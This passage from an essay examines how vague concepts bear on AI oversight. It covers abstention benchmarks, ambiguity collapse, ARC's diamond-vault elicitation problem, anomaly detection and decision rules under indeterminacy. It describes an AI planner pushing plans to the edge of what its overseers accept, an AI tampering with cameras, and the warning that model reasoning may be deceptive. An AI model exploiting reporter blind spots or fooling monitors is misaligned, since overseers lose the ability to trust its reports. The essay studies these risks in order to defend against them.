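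The results bear on the broader question of whether models can abstain at all. Some models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions well known to be unanswered and almost never on a set of medical questions with missing details. Size made little difference, since Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often on average. Improving a model's accuracy didn't reliably improve its abstention.

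Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, which such training emphasises. The researchers had made some of these questions unanswerable by deleting the information before the final question, and the reasoning models often invented what was missing. Giving one of them a larger reasoning budget raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of problems and fell on another. In a study of successive training stages in a different model, abstention dropped after the stage that rewarded answers a program could check, which suggests a likely cause. This fits the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe.

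The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports something similar for internal states, which encode whether a problem is solvable even when the model's answer doesn't reflect it. If that also holds for borderline questions, there may be more to elicit than the answers suggest. But an unsolvable problem usually lacks a piece of information, so this is another result about ignorance. Kirichenko and colleagues also warn that the logic in a model's written reasoning may be deceptive.

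They found that a system prompt listing situations in which to abstain helped both kinds of model without causing many needless refusals. Developers of a reporter could add "the concept doesn't settle the case" to such a list. The benchmark's models, which include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were several generations old by late 2026, so its rates are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. The gap in its categories matters more here, because testing newer models on the same questions wouldn't fill it.

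### Models that settle the meaning of a word

People already ask language models to apply words with disputed or blurred boundaries. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) call it *ambiguity collapse* when a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model settles on one, bypassing the discussion by which people would normally work out what the term means. They use "ambiguity" broadly, to include vagueness. In one form of collapse, the model forces a borderline case into a definite category, and the person who asked never learns that it was borderline. A reporter might show the same false determinacy about the diamond.

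Gur-Arieh and colleagues' clearest documented case is from 2023, when an Iowa school district used ChatGPT instead of human reviewers to screen its catalogue and comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts". They argue that a yes-or-no answer hides what makes a book hard to classify, and they use the Bible as an example of a borderline text. They think a user in this position needs a short explanation of why the book could be classified either way.

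A school official can at least open the book and check, whereas the vault's overseers can't inspect the diamond's atoms.

The other case concerns the rules that AI companies write for their models, such as principles about what is harmful or good for humanity, which a model may be trained to use in criticising its own answers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues, who had a panel of models apply Anthropic's rules to the same scenarios. The models disagreed about what counts as humanity's benefit in 85% of the scenarios. He and colleagues treat such disagreement as a fault to reduce by rewriting the rules or constraining how models interpret them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues take it as a sign that reasonable people could disagree too. They would be more worried if all the models agreed, because that would make one reading look like the only correct one.

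Both readings of the observed 85% rest on argument. Models might disagree because a rule has several good interpretations, because some models misread the scenario, or because their answers vary at random. Counting disagreements isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, offer a measure that goes part of the way. They ask each rater whether a rule permits a case and also whether it prohibits it. A rater who says only "permits" gets a value x of 1, one who says only "prohibits" gets 0, and one who says "neither" gets ½. If x̄ is the average over all raters, then

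disagreement = 4x̄(1 − x̄),

which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the rule is "Keep the diamond we put in the vault", the case is a plan that replaces half its atoms, and there are ten raters. If all ten say that the rule neither permits nor prohibits the plan, x̄ is ½ and the score is 1. If five say it permits the plan and five say it prohibits it, x̄ is again ½ and the score is again 1. But the total splits into two parts, one for indecision within each rater and one for differences between raters. In the first situation the whole score comes from indecision, and in the second it all comes from differences.

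This would help show whether a vague rule leaves everyone undecided or leads people to draw the line in different places. It can't distinguish vagueness from irrelevance or missing information, because a rater may also answer "neither" when a rule doesn't address the case. Dong and colleagues call their validation preliminary. They found that scores from simulated raters correlated substantially with scores from people, but checked this in only one domain, university rules about speech.

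Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that vague slogans and treaty clauses let people with different aims work together, and that a model which fixes the meaning could break up such a coalition. If so, vaguer proposals might attract wider support. Dong and colleagues also looked for this relationship in two large public discussions and didn't find it. Vaguer statements seemed to soften strong agreement without winning over opponents. This doesn't refute the argument, because online discussions differ from diplomacy, where negotiators choose vague wording deliberately. But the claim that people lose a benefit when a model settles a vague term needs evidence in each setting. The Iowa case needs less evidence, because the objection there is only that a definite answer hid a borderline one.

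## Whether treating "indeterminate" as a warning keeps people safe

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that people could deploy powerful AI safely even if it answered only clear questions honestly. They give the main argument in a single sentence, which we can expand into steps:

1. If the world is going well, it is clear that people are alive, healthy and happy.
2. So if this has become unclear, something has already gone wrong.
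3. Overseers would reject a plan that led there, whatever the answer to the unclear question.
4. So an AI doesn't need to answer unclear questions correctly.

The third step is only implicit in the original, but the conclusion depends on it. Suppose a plan would leave people in a state where it is unclear whether they are alive. If the reporter answers "no" or "indeterminate", the overseers reject the plan, so it hardly matters which of the two it gives. If it answers "yes", they approve the plan, because they have no sign that the case was unclear. So under this argument, wrong answers about ambiguous cases are acceptable only when they aren't reassuring.

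### Leaving hard questions to later selves

The argument supports a plan in which nobody has to decide today what a good future would be. Instead, people specify a process for working that out, and the AI aims at whatever the process would endorse. Nick Bostrom calls this approach *indirect normativity*. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) describes what was, to Christiano's knowledge, the first precise goal of this kind that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences. Christiano didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

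The 2021 version uses a chain of trusted people. Suppose Ana's AI is deciding whether to lock her door tonight.

1. The AI predicts what tomorrow's Ana will be like under each choice. Today's Ana asks the reporter what happened to each of them. If one missed a meal and the other ate, she would rather leave her decisions to the one who ate.
2. The AI predicts whom that later Ana would choose to decide after her.
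3. It repeats this many times, which should produce a series of wiser and wiser delegates.
4. It takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

Ana only has to judge what happens to her over the next day or so, not the next century. Her later selves can judge what she doesn't yet understand. By default she delegates to a near-future version of herself, but she can choose another person or a machine if she thinks they would decide more wisely. The AI couldn't predict a distant delegate's views in any detail. Christiano and colleagues hope it won't have to, because it can keep people safe, acquire resources useful for many purposes, and wait for people to work out what they want.

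Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger writing as a guest of the research organisation Forethought, would give people a smaller role by handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result. The blogger thinks this would be much better than keeping humans in control. Under Christiano and colleagues' plan, this handover would happen only if one of the delegates chose it.

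The chain works only if the early delegates survive and remain people whom today's Ana would trust. The reporter is meant to establish this by answering ordinary questions, like whether Ana has eaten.

### Counting "indeterminate" as "no"

The argument suggests that overseers should approve a plan only if the reporter answers "yes" to every safety question, counting "indeterminate" as "no". They have to phrase each question so that "yes" is the reassuring answer. If they asked "Has anyone died?" and counted "indeterminate" as "no", they would treat an indeterminate answer as reassuring and approve plans they meant to reject.

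ARC proposes similar caution in its 2022 follow-up. To protect the diamond, ARC would choose only plans for which the diamond appears safe and this appearance has no plausible abnormal cause.

Under the 65% reporter, the AI that gains a little from every atom it replaces could replace almost 65% of the diamond. With an honest reporter and the new rule, it can replace only 30%, because beyond that point the reporter answers "indeterminate". The rule works under either of the main theories of vagueness. An epistemicist would stop the AI at 30% because nobody knows that the diamond is still the same one beyond that point, and a supervaluationist would stop it there because the diamond is no longer determinately the same one.

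The rule is harder to apply to people, because the first premise is false if taken literally. Many people today are neither clearly happy nor clearly unhappy. A dying person may pass through a stage at which it is unclear whether "alive" still applies. An AI that had to reject every future containing such people would have to reject nearly every future, including the one in which it did nothing.

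Overseers could reject only plans that turn a clear "yes" into "indeterminate". Under this rule, if Ana would have been borderline happy anyway, her mood would not count against locking the door. But the AI would have to predict what would happen without the plan as well as with it. Overseers could instead ask coarser questions, such as whether Ana has eaten and whether anyone has shot her, which have clear answers more often but also miss more.

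### When no "indeterminate" arrives

The rule has no effect if the reporter answers "yes" to a borderline question. A human simulator will answer "yes" whenever the stone looks untouched. Even a reporter trained on some stones labelled "borderline" might answer "yes" up to about 45%, and the rule would then limit the AI to 45% instead of 30%.

An AI can be safe without knowing whether a half-replaced diamond is the same diamond, but its reporter must at least avoid answering "yes". Christiano and colleagues' formal success condition doesn't guarantee that, which weakens the case for leaving borderline questions out of elicitation research.

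Some changes also do harm without making any answer unclear. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips in the world as possible. You watch the marketer's ten-second advertisement, and five years later you decide to devote your time to making paperclips. You are clearly alive and healthy, and you may be happy. The reporter answers "yes" to every safety question, and an overseer who looks through the five years finds nothing wrong.

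Their remedy is to compare you with the versions of you who watched other advertisements. You had no strong preference beforehand about which advertisement to watch, and almost all the other versions think the paperclip future is bad. The one version who disagrees is therefore suspect, even if nobody understands how the advertisement worked. Christiano and colleagues call this their best current guess and say that formalizing it raises many complications. For example, the AI would have to predict what would have happened if an adversary had acted differently. If the remedy works, it protects people from manipulation that the rule about "indeterminate" doesn't cover.

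### Good changes that the rule would block

Suppose a disease is slowly destroying a patient's neurons, and surgeons can replace them one at a time with devices that do the same job. The patient notices no difference after any single replacement. People will disagree about whether the person at the end is the person who began the treatment, and many will find the middle of the process borderline. If the borderline region starts at 30%, as it does for the diamond, the rule stops the treatment there, and the patient may die of the disease.

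Questions about causal history help with this case. In Christiano and colleagues' example, Bob says "Paris" because a machine has taken over part of his brain. This is a clear failure because his answer no longer comes from what he had learned. If the devices preserve what the patient's own neurons had stored, she says "Paris" because she learned it at school, or for a reason very close to that, so overseers could approve her treatment and still reject Bob's machine. However, she behaves as she used to only because someone designed the devices to copy her neurons, and Christiano and colleagues treat that kind of extra work as a sign of trouble. Overseers would need to know more than that the cause is unusual. They might ask whether the patient agreed to the treatment while she was still clearly herself, and whether the surgeons told her what it involved.

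Caution about causes can also block plans with clear results. Vaniver, a commenter on ARC's follow-up, argues that in the typical important case, such as developing a safe cure for cancer, people want something done for unusual reasons. A cured patient is clearly alive and healthy, so treating "indeterminate" as a warning would allow the cure. A rule that rejected abnormal causes might not, because no patient had recovered that way before. The two kinds of caution make different mistakes, so overseers who applied both strictly would lose both the cancer cure and the neural devices.

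ARC acknowledges the problem but replies that an AI can still do superhuman work if the cause of the final observation remains normal, as when a diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. ARC also suggests that flagging an unusual situation for human oversight may be enough for some dangers, such as an AI that behaves well only until people deploy it. Overseers could likewise treat "indeterminate" as a reason to pause and investigate. This seems to me the best version of the rule for medical treatments, where there is often time to do so. It offers less protection against a plan that nobody can understand even after investigating it.

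Another remedy is meant to separate harmless novelty from tampering. According to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, ARC has considered asking what the cameras would show if the AI carried out only part of its plan. Half of an honest defence might lose the diamond, but the cameras would still agree with one another. Half of a plan to tamper with two cameras might leave one showing a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. The test could therefore let an unfamiliar defence through. But it wouldn't detect slow replacement, because replacing half the atoms leaves a stone that looks the same on every camera. According to the critique, tampering might also escape the test if the AI hired people to do it, and nobody has worked out how to run the test.

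Experiments give limited support to detectors of unusual causes. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* describes detectors that use a model's internal features to flag cases that differ substantially from those in training. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks but not on others. The tasks also used cases known to be normal or anomalous, whereas overseers would disagree about whether the neural treatment was anomalous.

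### When ordinary concepts stop applying

In the cases so far, the AI has always had a clearly acceptable plan to fall back on. It might not have one if people routinely paused their minds for decades, copied them, or merged with one another for a week and then separated. "Is Ana alive?" may have no clear answer while her mind is paused, and "Did Ana survive?" may have none after she merges with someone and they separate, each with half her memories. If every available future is like this, the rule rejects all of them, and the AI would need a separate rule for choosing among borderline outcomes.

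Christiano and colleagues can reply that today's overseers never have to judge such a world. They accept that some questions, such as whether an alien form of life matters morally, may require concepts that people don't yet have. Their plan leaves those questions to delegates who live closer to the changes and have had time to develop the concepts. Someone who grew up among paused minds might answer "Is Ana alive?" as easily as we answer the same question about someone asleep.

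The chain of delegates, however, resembles a sorites series. Suppose the AI replaces 1% of the diamond's original atoms every night, and the overseers compare each morning's stone with the previous day's. They answer "yes" every morning, and after 100 nights none of the original atoms is left. The overseers can avoid this by comparing each morning's stone with the original. But if Ana's delegates all had to be clearly similar to today's Ana, they could never change as much as the plan requires. If each delegate only has to resemble the previous one, the chain can end with someone today's Ana would not trust.

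Christiano and colleagues don't rely on similarity alone. Each delegate looks at what would happen to possible successors and chooses the one whose decisions they most trust. The successor can therefore be very different from today's Ana, provided the delegates before them approved of how each change came about. This is a good reply, because people already judge education and religious conversion partly in this way. It still depends on small errors not building up. If each daily handover had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of going badly wrong and nobody ever corrected a mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten years (3,650 handovers) would be

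1 − 0.9999^3,650 ≈ 0.31.

Christiano and colleagues consider this sort of risk essentially inevitable. People already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow, so the same risk would exist without AI.

AI might still increase the risk by speeding up change, since each delegate would have less time to get used to new conditions before judging the next ones. Christiano and colleagues consider a slightly altered atmosphere that causes no obvious harm at first but gradually drives people mad. An observer might never notice a moment when things went wrong. They suggest that the AI should, where possible, keep people in the kinds of conditions they are adapted to, and that humanity should take a "slow conservative path" at first.

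Slow change would give concepts time to adapt and keep clearly acceptable plans available for longer. But people may not be able to wait, and the safety argument is much weaker if they can't. Christiano and colleagues assume that keeping people safe while their AI acquires resources is relatively easy, and they want cautious people to remain competitive with everyone else. If a rival who accepts borderline changes gains a large advantage, cautious people may have to either accept such changes too or lose control of their future.

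### A planner at the edge of "yes"

The rule replaces the boundary between "yes" and "no" with one between "yes" and "indeterminate", but higher-order vagueness makes the new boundary unclear too. If one reasonable account of usage puts the new boundary at 30% and another puts it at 35%, an AI that gains from every atom will tend to choose plans that fall between the two.

A wide safety margin deals with this well in the case of the diamond. Overseers could forbid the AI to replace more than 20% of the atoms. The figure is arbitrary, but a diamond with up to 20% of its atoms replaced is clearly still the same diamond, so overseers don't need to find the exact point where this stops being clear. The predictor can also count the share of atoms replaced. If its count might be wrong by up to 4 percentage points, the AI's search will tend to favour plans for which the count is too low, but even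 then the true share can't exceed 24%. The limit does rule out some harmless replacements.

Overseers have no single quantity to limit when the changes are to a person. A plan might alter someone's memories, character, body and friendships, each by an amount that seems clearly acceptable alone. An AI that gained from all these changes would push each one up to its margin, and the combined result might be borderline. Overseers could also limit the total change, but they would have to decide how much a lost memory matters compared with a lost friend. They could ask directly whether the person is still clearly the same person, but that again relies on the reporter to recognise a borderline case. Wide margins still help because they leave more room for mistakes about the total, but they also rule out more changes that people might want.

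A safety margin can also lead to rejecting safe plans, as ARC's cautious test shows. The test treats a cause as possibly bad if it accounts for no more of the training cases than tampering might. Suppose tampering might account for one case in a billion, and the diamond normally stays in view for a billion different reasons, all equally common. Each reason is then as rare as tampering might be, so the test could reject a safe plan. ARC considers such errors mild and manageable, and suggests preparing the training data more carefully or asking the AI for plans that rely on the usual reasons in roughly the usual proportions.

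### Which readings, and what depends on them

An honest "indeterminate" gives an overseer enough information to reject a plan, but not enough to decide whether to make an exception. On a supervaluationist account, the overseer learns that the plan's result satisfies some admissible readings of the question and fails others, but not which readings these are or what would follow from adopting each.

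Suppose devices have replaced 60% of the patient's neurons, and the reporter says it is indeterminate whether she is the same person. Two of the readings in play might be these:

| Reading of "the same person" | Answer | What the treatment did, on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with her memories and character | Yes | It saved her life |
| Someone with at least half of her original neurons | No | It ended her life and left someone similar in her place |

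Now suppose a diamond is the tip of a drill, and 60% of its atoms have been replaced. It is the original diamond on some readings and not on others, but the drill works equally well either way. The reporter answers "indeterminate" both here and in the patient's case, although an overseer could reasonably ignore that answer for the drill and should take it very seriously for the patient. If the diamond were a family heirloom, the owner might care a great deal about which reading to adopt.

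A more useful reporter would add the underlying facts, the main readings and the practical consequences of each. It couldn't settle how much those consequences matter, because Christiano and colleagues place judging how good an action's results are far outside narrow elicitation. Overseers also couldn't easily tell whether its list of readings was complete. A reporter that left out the second row of the table would make the treatment look harmless, even if everything it reported was true. Overseers can reduce this danger by drawing up some readings themselves and asking about each one separately. For example, narrow elicitation covers "Does she have at least half of her original neurons?" because that question has a clear answer, even though it doesn't cover "Is she the same person?"

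## How to choose when the outcome of every option is indeterminate

An overseer who can reject a plan doesn't have to decide whether a half-treated patient is still the same person. But sometimes doing nothing also has an indeterminate result, and the overseer still has to choose. In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams works out rules for such choices, using a case with two options, neither of them safe.

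### Alpha, Omega and the broker

Alpha is about to enter the Cabinet, a machine imagined by the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. Omega is the person who comes out. The machine disrupts Alpha just enough to make it indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. What disruption that takes depends on the reader's theory of personal identity. For example, the machine might erase some of Alpha's memories and plans but not others. Alpha knows exactly what the machine will do, so he isn't missing any information.

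A broker offers Alpha the chance to invest $100 now, which will bring Omega thousands. Alpha could instead spend the money on a party before he enters the Cabinet. He is entirely selfish, so the years after the Cabinet and the payout matter to him only if he is the one who gets them. He values his life up to the Cabinet at −100, the years afterwards at +100, the payout at +100 and the party at +10.

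| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

Suppose first that the machine is merely risky. Half the time it lets people through unharmed, and half the time it destroys them and builds someone else. Alpha can then average:

Invest: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0

Reject: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40

He should invest, and the same sum favours investing whenever his chance of surviving is above 10%.

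In the original Cabinet, the machine does the same thing every time and Alpha already knows what that is, so the 0.5 can't be a probability about what the machine will do. An epistemicist can instead treat it as a credence about where the boundary of "same person" lies. Someone who thinks there is no hidden boundary needs either a different reason for averaging or a different rule for choosing.

### Caprice and Randomize

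Williams represents Alpha's state of mind as a set of combinations of beliefs and desires, one for each sharpening of "same person". On some sharpenings Alpha is sure that he will be rich, and on the others he is sure that a stranger will be. A rule called *Caprice* permits any act that is best on at least one sharpening, so Alpha may invest or reject.

Caprice permits Alpha to reject every such offer, or to invest only when the prize exceeds a figure he has settled on. Williams wants to rule these patterns out and defend an inconstant one, in which Alpha would sometimes invest and sometimes reject if we wiped his memory and repeated the same offer.

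The argument for inconstancy works by elimination. One premise is that identity is what matters in survival, so a selfish person should consider someone's welfare if and only if he is that person. If Alpha rejects the offer however large the prize, he is ignoring Omega's welfare, which is right only if Omega is someone else. If he always accepts, he is treating Omega as himself. Either way, he acts as though the question had an answer. Williams argues that a fixed threshold makes sense only for people who accept epistemicism or degrees of truth, so inconstancy is the only option left. The argument won't persuade anyone who, like Derek Parfit, denies that identity is what matters. It also seems to rely too quickly on Alpha's choices as evidence of what he cares about, since he might keep rejecting the offer out of caution.

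Williams adds a second rule, *Randomize*, to get inconstancy. If investing is recommended under a share *k* of the sharpenings, Alpha should invest with probability *k*. If that share is half, he is as likely to invest as to reject.

Alpha may choose at random between investing and rejecting, but he may not accept a coin toss that gives him the same chances. Suppose the broker offers to settle the matter with a fair coin and adds a bonus worth +1. On the sharpenings where Alpha is Omega, the toss is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56, less than the 100 from investing. On the others, it is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−90) + 1 = −94, worse than the −90 from rejecting. The toss is not the best option on any sharpening, so Alpha may not accept it. Williams calls this result intriguing and puzzling but finds no argument that it is wrong.

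### How one choice limits the next

Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers him half his money back if he cancels the deal. Cancelling is worth +5 if he is Omega, because he gets his later years and a mediocre party, and −95 if he isn't. It is the best option on the sharpenings where Omega is someone else, so Caprice seems to permit it. But investing and then cancelling leaves Alpha worse off on every sharpening than refusing to invest at the start, which was worth +10 if he is Omega and −90 if he isn't. If he randomized at even odds for each choice, he would invest and then cancel a quarter of the time.

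Williams's remedy is for Alpha to keep a list of sharpenings and, whenever he acts, remove those on which that act was not recommended. After he invests, only the sharpenings on which he is Omega remain, and on all of them he should refuse the refund.

The moral version is more persuasive, because money pumps can look like a technicality. In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams imagines the broker offering Alpha a holiday now in exchange for hard labour by Omega later. This is acceptable if Omega is Alpha and repugnant if Omega is someone else. Later, Alpha has to assign more labour either to Omega or to Beta, who is definitely a third person and would have to do only half as much. Giving it to Beta is right only if Omega isn't Alpha. If Alpha takes the holiday and then makes Beta work, he has switched from relying on being Omega to relying on not being Omega because it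 suited him, and no sharpening makes both acts acceptable.

In a series of small steps, the same bookkeeping makes each answer affect the next. With 40 possible cut-offs for "the same diamond", someone asked only about the half-replaced stone has a 50% chance of saying "same". If they instead classify the stone after each additional 1% of replacement and have already said "same" at 49%, only 21 cut-offs are left. Of these, 20 give "same" again, so the chance rises to about 95%. Williams thinks this explains the pressure people feel to go on agreeing in a sorites series, though he isn't sure that the numbers fit how people behave.

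Adam Elga found a problem with the scheme. Suppose the broker will pay Alpha a few dollars to wait five minutes before deciding. Waiting costs Alpha nothing and leaves both options open. But he knows that he will choose at random then, so waiting has the same value as the coin, 56 or −94, and the rule forbids it.

Williams's most ambitious reply is that choosing under indeterminacy means making up one's mind. When Alpha invests, he comes to believe that he is Omega, on no grounds except that he had to do something. On each sharpening, we can then assume that Alpha will later be rational by that sharpening's standard. Waiting is worth 101 on the sharpenings where he is Omega, because he will go on to invest, and −89 on the others, because he will go on to reject. Either way, waiting is better than acting now. On a more modest reply, Alpha's beliefs don't change, and the crossed-off sharpenings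 are only a record of his plans.

Moss (2015) objects to Williams's theory in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* and defends time-slice theories instead. On these theories, what you ought to do now depends on your present state of mind, and your history matters only through its effects on that state. So the mere fact that Alpha invested yesterday can't require him to refuse the refund. But if investing changed his belief, the new belief is part of his present state, and the two sides agree about the refund. They can still disagree about whether an arbitrary act should change a belief. Elga had already objected that a similar rule for ordinary uncertainty changes people's beliefs without giving them any evidence.

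Moss supports time-slice theories by analogy with people torn between incommensurable values, such as art and the relief of suffering. The analogy is a good one, but it can also be used against these theories. According to Williams, Ruth Chang holds that resolving one such conflict commits you to resolving similar ones in the same way. Otherwise you could give up a good option for one that is neither better nor worse, then give that up for a slightly poorer version of what you started with.

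### An option that nobody should take

Caprice has a simpler fault, which doesn't depend on a sequence of choices. In *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, Bales (2017) describes Alice entering the Cabinet with three options. *Wealth* gives $20,000 to the person who comes out, *Pittance* gives that person $1, and *Generous* makes that person watch Alice's brother Bob receive $100,000. Alice hates Bob and would rather he stayed poor, but if she has to watch, she feels a family duty and values his gain as much as her own.

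| | She is the one who comes out | Someone else comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Generous | Wealth and Pittance, tied |
| Middle | Wealth | |
| Worst | Pittance | Generous |

Caprice permits Pittance because it ties for best in the right-hand column. But Wealth is just as good in that column and $19,999 better in the other, so Alice would be foolish to take the dollar. Randomize doesn't rule out Pittance either, because Williams suggests that people may do as they like when a sharpening ranks two acts equally. The example also counts against the more cautious view that there is no fact about whether to choose an option that is indeterminately permissible, since it is a fact that Alice shouldn't choose Pittance.

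Bales concludes that nobody should choose an option if another is at least as good on every sharpening and better on some. This condition is hard to dispute, and adding it to Caprice repairs the rule with few drawbacks. The repaired rule, which Bales calls *Modest*, allows any option that is best on some sharpening and meets this condition.

The right choice is less clear when an option is best on no sharpening but fairly good on all of them. Williams's example is a patient on the borderline between life and death. The values below are invented for this example.

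| | Alive | Dead |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent, expensive treatment | +100 | −60 |
| Mediocre, cheap treatment | +70 | −10 |
| No treatment | −100 | 0 |

If doctors don't know whether the patient is alive and think both possibilities equally likely, the cheap treatment has the highest average value, at 30, compared with 20 and −50 for the other two options. But Williams forbids the cheap treatment if it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive. Choosing it is then determinately a mistake, because the expensive treatment is better on one sharpening and no treatment is better on the other. Modest also forbids it.

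This reasoning would also rule out sensible hedging under ordinary uncertainty. A doctor may rightly prescribe a drug that she knows isn't the best one, because she can't tell which of two other drugs would cure the patient and which would kill. Bales leaves it open whether indeterminacy is like uncertainty in this respect. For people who think it is, he offers a second rule, which is to add up each option's value over all the sharpenings and choose the option with the highest total.

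A purely ordinal form of hedging, which allows any option that passes Bales's test, is too lax. Bertha, for example, can choose $100 now, $1,000 for whoever comes out of the Cabinet, or a split of $50.01 now and $50.01 for whoever comes out. The split gives her two cents more than the $100 if she survives and $49.99 less if she doesn't. It passes the test but is a poor bargain, and recognizing this requires comparing amounts as well as rankings.

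### Three kinds of theory

Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, surveys the wider field for moral choices and picks the most promising version of each kind of theory.

One kind of theory treats indeterminacy as a source of ordinary uncertainty, so people can apply their existing rules for risk. Epistemicism is the obvious example, but Williams doubts that it works for moral words. Suppose people on a planet much like ours use strict rules to decide which acts to call "permissible", while we use consequences. Visitors would think the two groups disagree about what is permissible, which suggests that the word keeps its meaning even when usage varies widely. But Williamson's explanation of why boundaries are hidden depends on meanings shifting with usage. Williams therefore prefers Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron's view that indeterminacy is a basic feature of the world and uncertainty is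 still the right response to it.

Even then, whether we should average depends on what we are uncertain about. Suppose an outcome is worth 1 if a vague condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and the alternative is worth 0.8 for certain. If we are uncertain about a *fact*, and think both answers equally likely, the outcome is worth 0.5 and we should take the alternative. If we are uncertain about what is *valuable*, Williams thinks we shouldn't include our uncertainty in the calculation. The outcome is then worth either 1 or 0, and we don't know whether to choose it. He leans towards calling the uncertainty factual but knows of no compelling argument for that.

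Other theories revise the logic of truth. Williams explains them with a bower bird that collects blue objects. It can peck right and add one blue object, or peck left and add two that are borderline blue. If the bird counts an object only when it is *true* that the object is blue, pecking left adds nothing on a theory where borderline claims are neither true nor false, and two where they are both. Where they are true to a degree, pecking left adds 1.2 if each object is blue to degree 0.6, and 0.8 if the degree is 0.4. Each theory therefore gives the bird a definite answer, although the colour of the objects is indeterminate. The overseers' practice of counting "indeterminate" as "no" resembles the first theory, on which borderline claims are not true.

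The device doesn't help when it is indeterminate which act is permissible. Suppose you have promised the bird something blue, and you have a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. You should obviously bring the spoon. Theories with only "neither" or "both" have trouble explaining why the fork isn't as acceptable. A theory with degrees does better, because bringing the spoon is permissible to a higher degree. Williams therefore picks the degree theory as the best of this group.

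The remaining kind of account is his own, on which people have to make up their minds. When someone is deciding, an act is permissible if it isn't determinately wrong, because nobody could condemn it without taking a side on the indeterminate question, and the critic's side would be as arbitrary as the agent's. He still prefers the spoon, because someone who brings the fork can do the right thing only by luck. For the same reason, he thinks people who have made such a choice on a grave matter are right to feel uneasy afterwards. They may now believe that they acted well, but they know that they could just as easily have done the opposite.

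### Where the rules part

The table applies these rules to the broker's offer, first assuming that Alpha is Omega on 50% of the sharpenings, then on 30%.

| Rule | Half the sharpenings | 30% of the sharpenings |
|---|---|---|
| Caprice or Modest | Either | Either |
| Randomize | Invest with a 50% chance | Invest with a 30% chance |
| Average over the sharpenings | Invest (0 against −40) | Invest (−40 against −60) |
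| Pick what is permissible to the highest degree | Either | Reject |
| Pick the option whose worst case is least bad | Reject (−90 against −100) | Reject (−90 against −100) |
| Count Omega's gains only if it is true that Omega is Alpha, and borderline claims are not true | Reject | Reject |
| The same, but borderline claims are both true and false | Invest | Invest |

At 30%, averaging favors investing, but degrees of permissibility favor rejecting. Rejecting is better on 70% of the sharpenings, but only by 10, while investing is better by 90 on the rest. A rule based only on how often an option is right ignores the size of the stakes. Williams acknowledges that the equivalent rule for ordinary uncertainty is well known to be mistaken.

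Going by the worst sharpening also ignores the stakes. Alpha would reject the offer even if Omega stood to receive a billion dollars, because the money makes no difference on the sharpening where Omega is a stranger. That is a lot to give up to avoid a loss of 10. The rule looks better when the worst case is a death, and Williams suggests that following it may be a way to avoid being reckless, even if it doesn't settle what is permissible.

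Averaging takes the stakes into account, but it needs weights for the sharpenings, and there is no obvious source for them. Bales's basic rule weights them equally, though he allows that someone might give more weight to survival when the person who comes out closely resembles the one who went in. Rough weights are often enough when one side has much more at stake. In the broker's case, investing wins on any weighting that gives survival more than 10%. When the options are closer, averaging gives implausibly precise verdicts. Williams describes a choice between an arts charity and a homeless shelter, with no settled rate of exchange between the two kinds of good. On one acceptable rate the arts charity scores 8 and the shelter 15, and on another they score 12 and 10. Adding 1 to the arts charity's score would leave people just as torn, but if the averages had been tied, averaging would now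 favor the arts charity.

For overseers, averaging with a range of plausible weights seems the most useful of these rules. If the same option ranks first across the range, they can act on it. If it doesn't, they learn that the choice depends on a question only they can settle. Randomizing would let two panels with the same facts and values treat identical patients differently, and neither panel could give the patient a reason.

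### Whether to care about the vague question at all

All these rules assume that Alpha may rationally care whether Omega is *him*, apart from how Omega's body, memories and plans relate to his. Andrew Bacon denies this in *Vagueness and Thought* (2018). His view, as Spencer describes it in *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague* (2022), is that it is irrational to care about a vague matter for its own sake.

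Bacon thinks that once you know everything precise about a situation, you have no reason to care how any vague matter turns out. Similarly, someone who jumps from a plane cares whether an expert packed the parachute only because they care whether it will open, and if they knew it would open, it would be strange to keep worrying about who packed it. You can care whether a fossil is very old, but if you know its exact age and everything else precise about it, you have no reason to mind whether "very old" applies. Bacon allows that you may still be uncertain whether it applies, because he holds, like the epistemicists, that the question has an answer. In *Vagueness and Decision*, a chapter of the same book, he discusses how vague beliefs and desires can make a concrete difference to what people do.

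If Bacon is right, Alpha's table should have only one column. Omega's situation is the same in every precise respect in the two current columns, so Alpha has to give it a single value. Suppose he decides that Omega keeps about half of what he cares about in himself, and so counts Omega's years and riches at half their value. Investing is then worth −100 + 50 + 50 = 0, and rejecting is worth −100 + 50 + 10 = −40. The risky machine gives the same figures, but here the halving reflects how much Alpha cares about someone related to him in this way, not a probability.

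A difficulty for Bacon's view is that much of what people seem to value for its own sake has borderline cases, including friendship, knowledge and the absence of pain. Spencer doesn't think this refutes Bacon. In the case of pain, we can care about how much something hurts, and it would be bizarre to also care whether that amount is enough to count as "pain". But Spencer argues that truth is an exception, and that it can be rational to care about it for its own sake even if it is vague.

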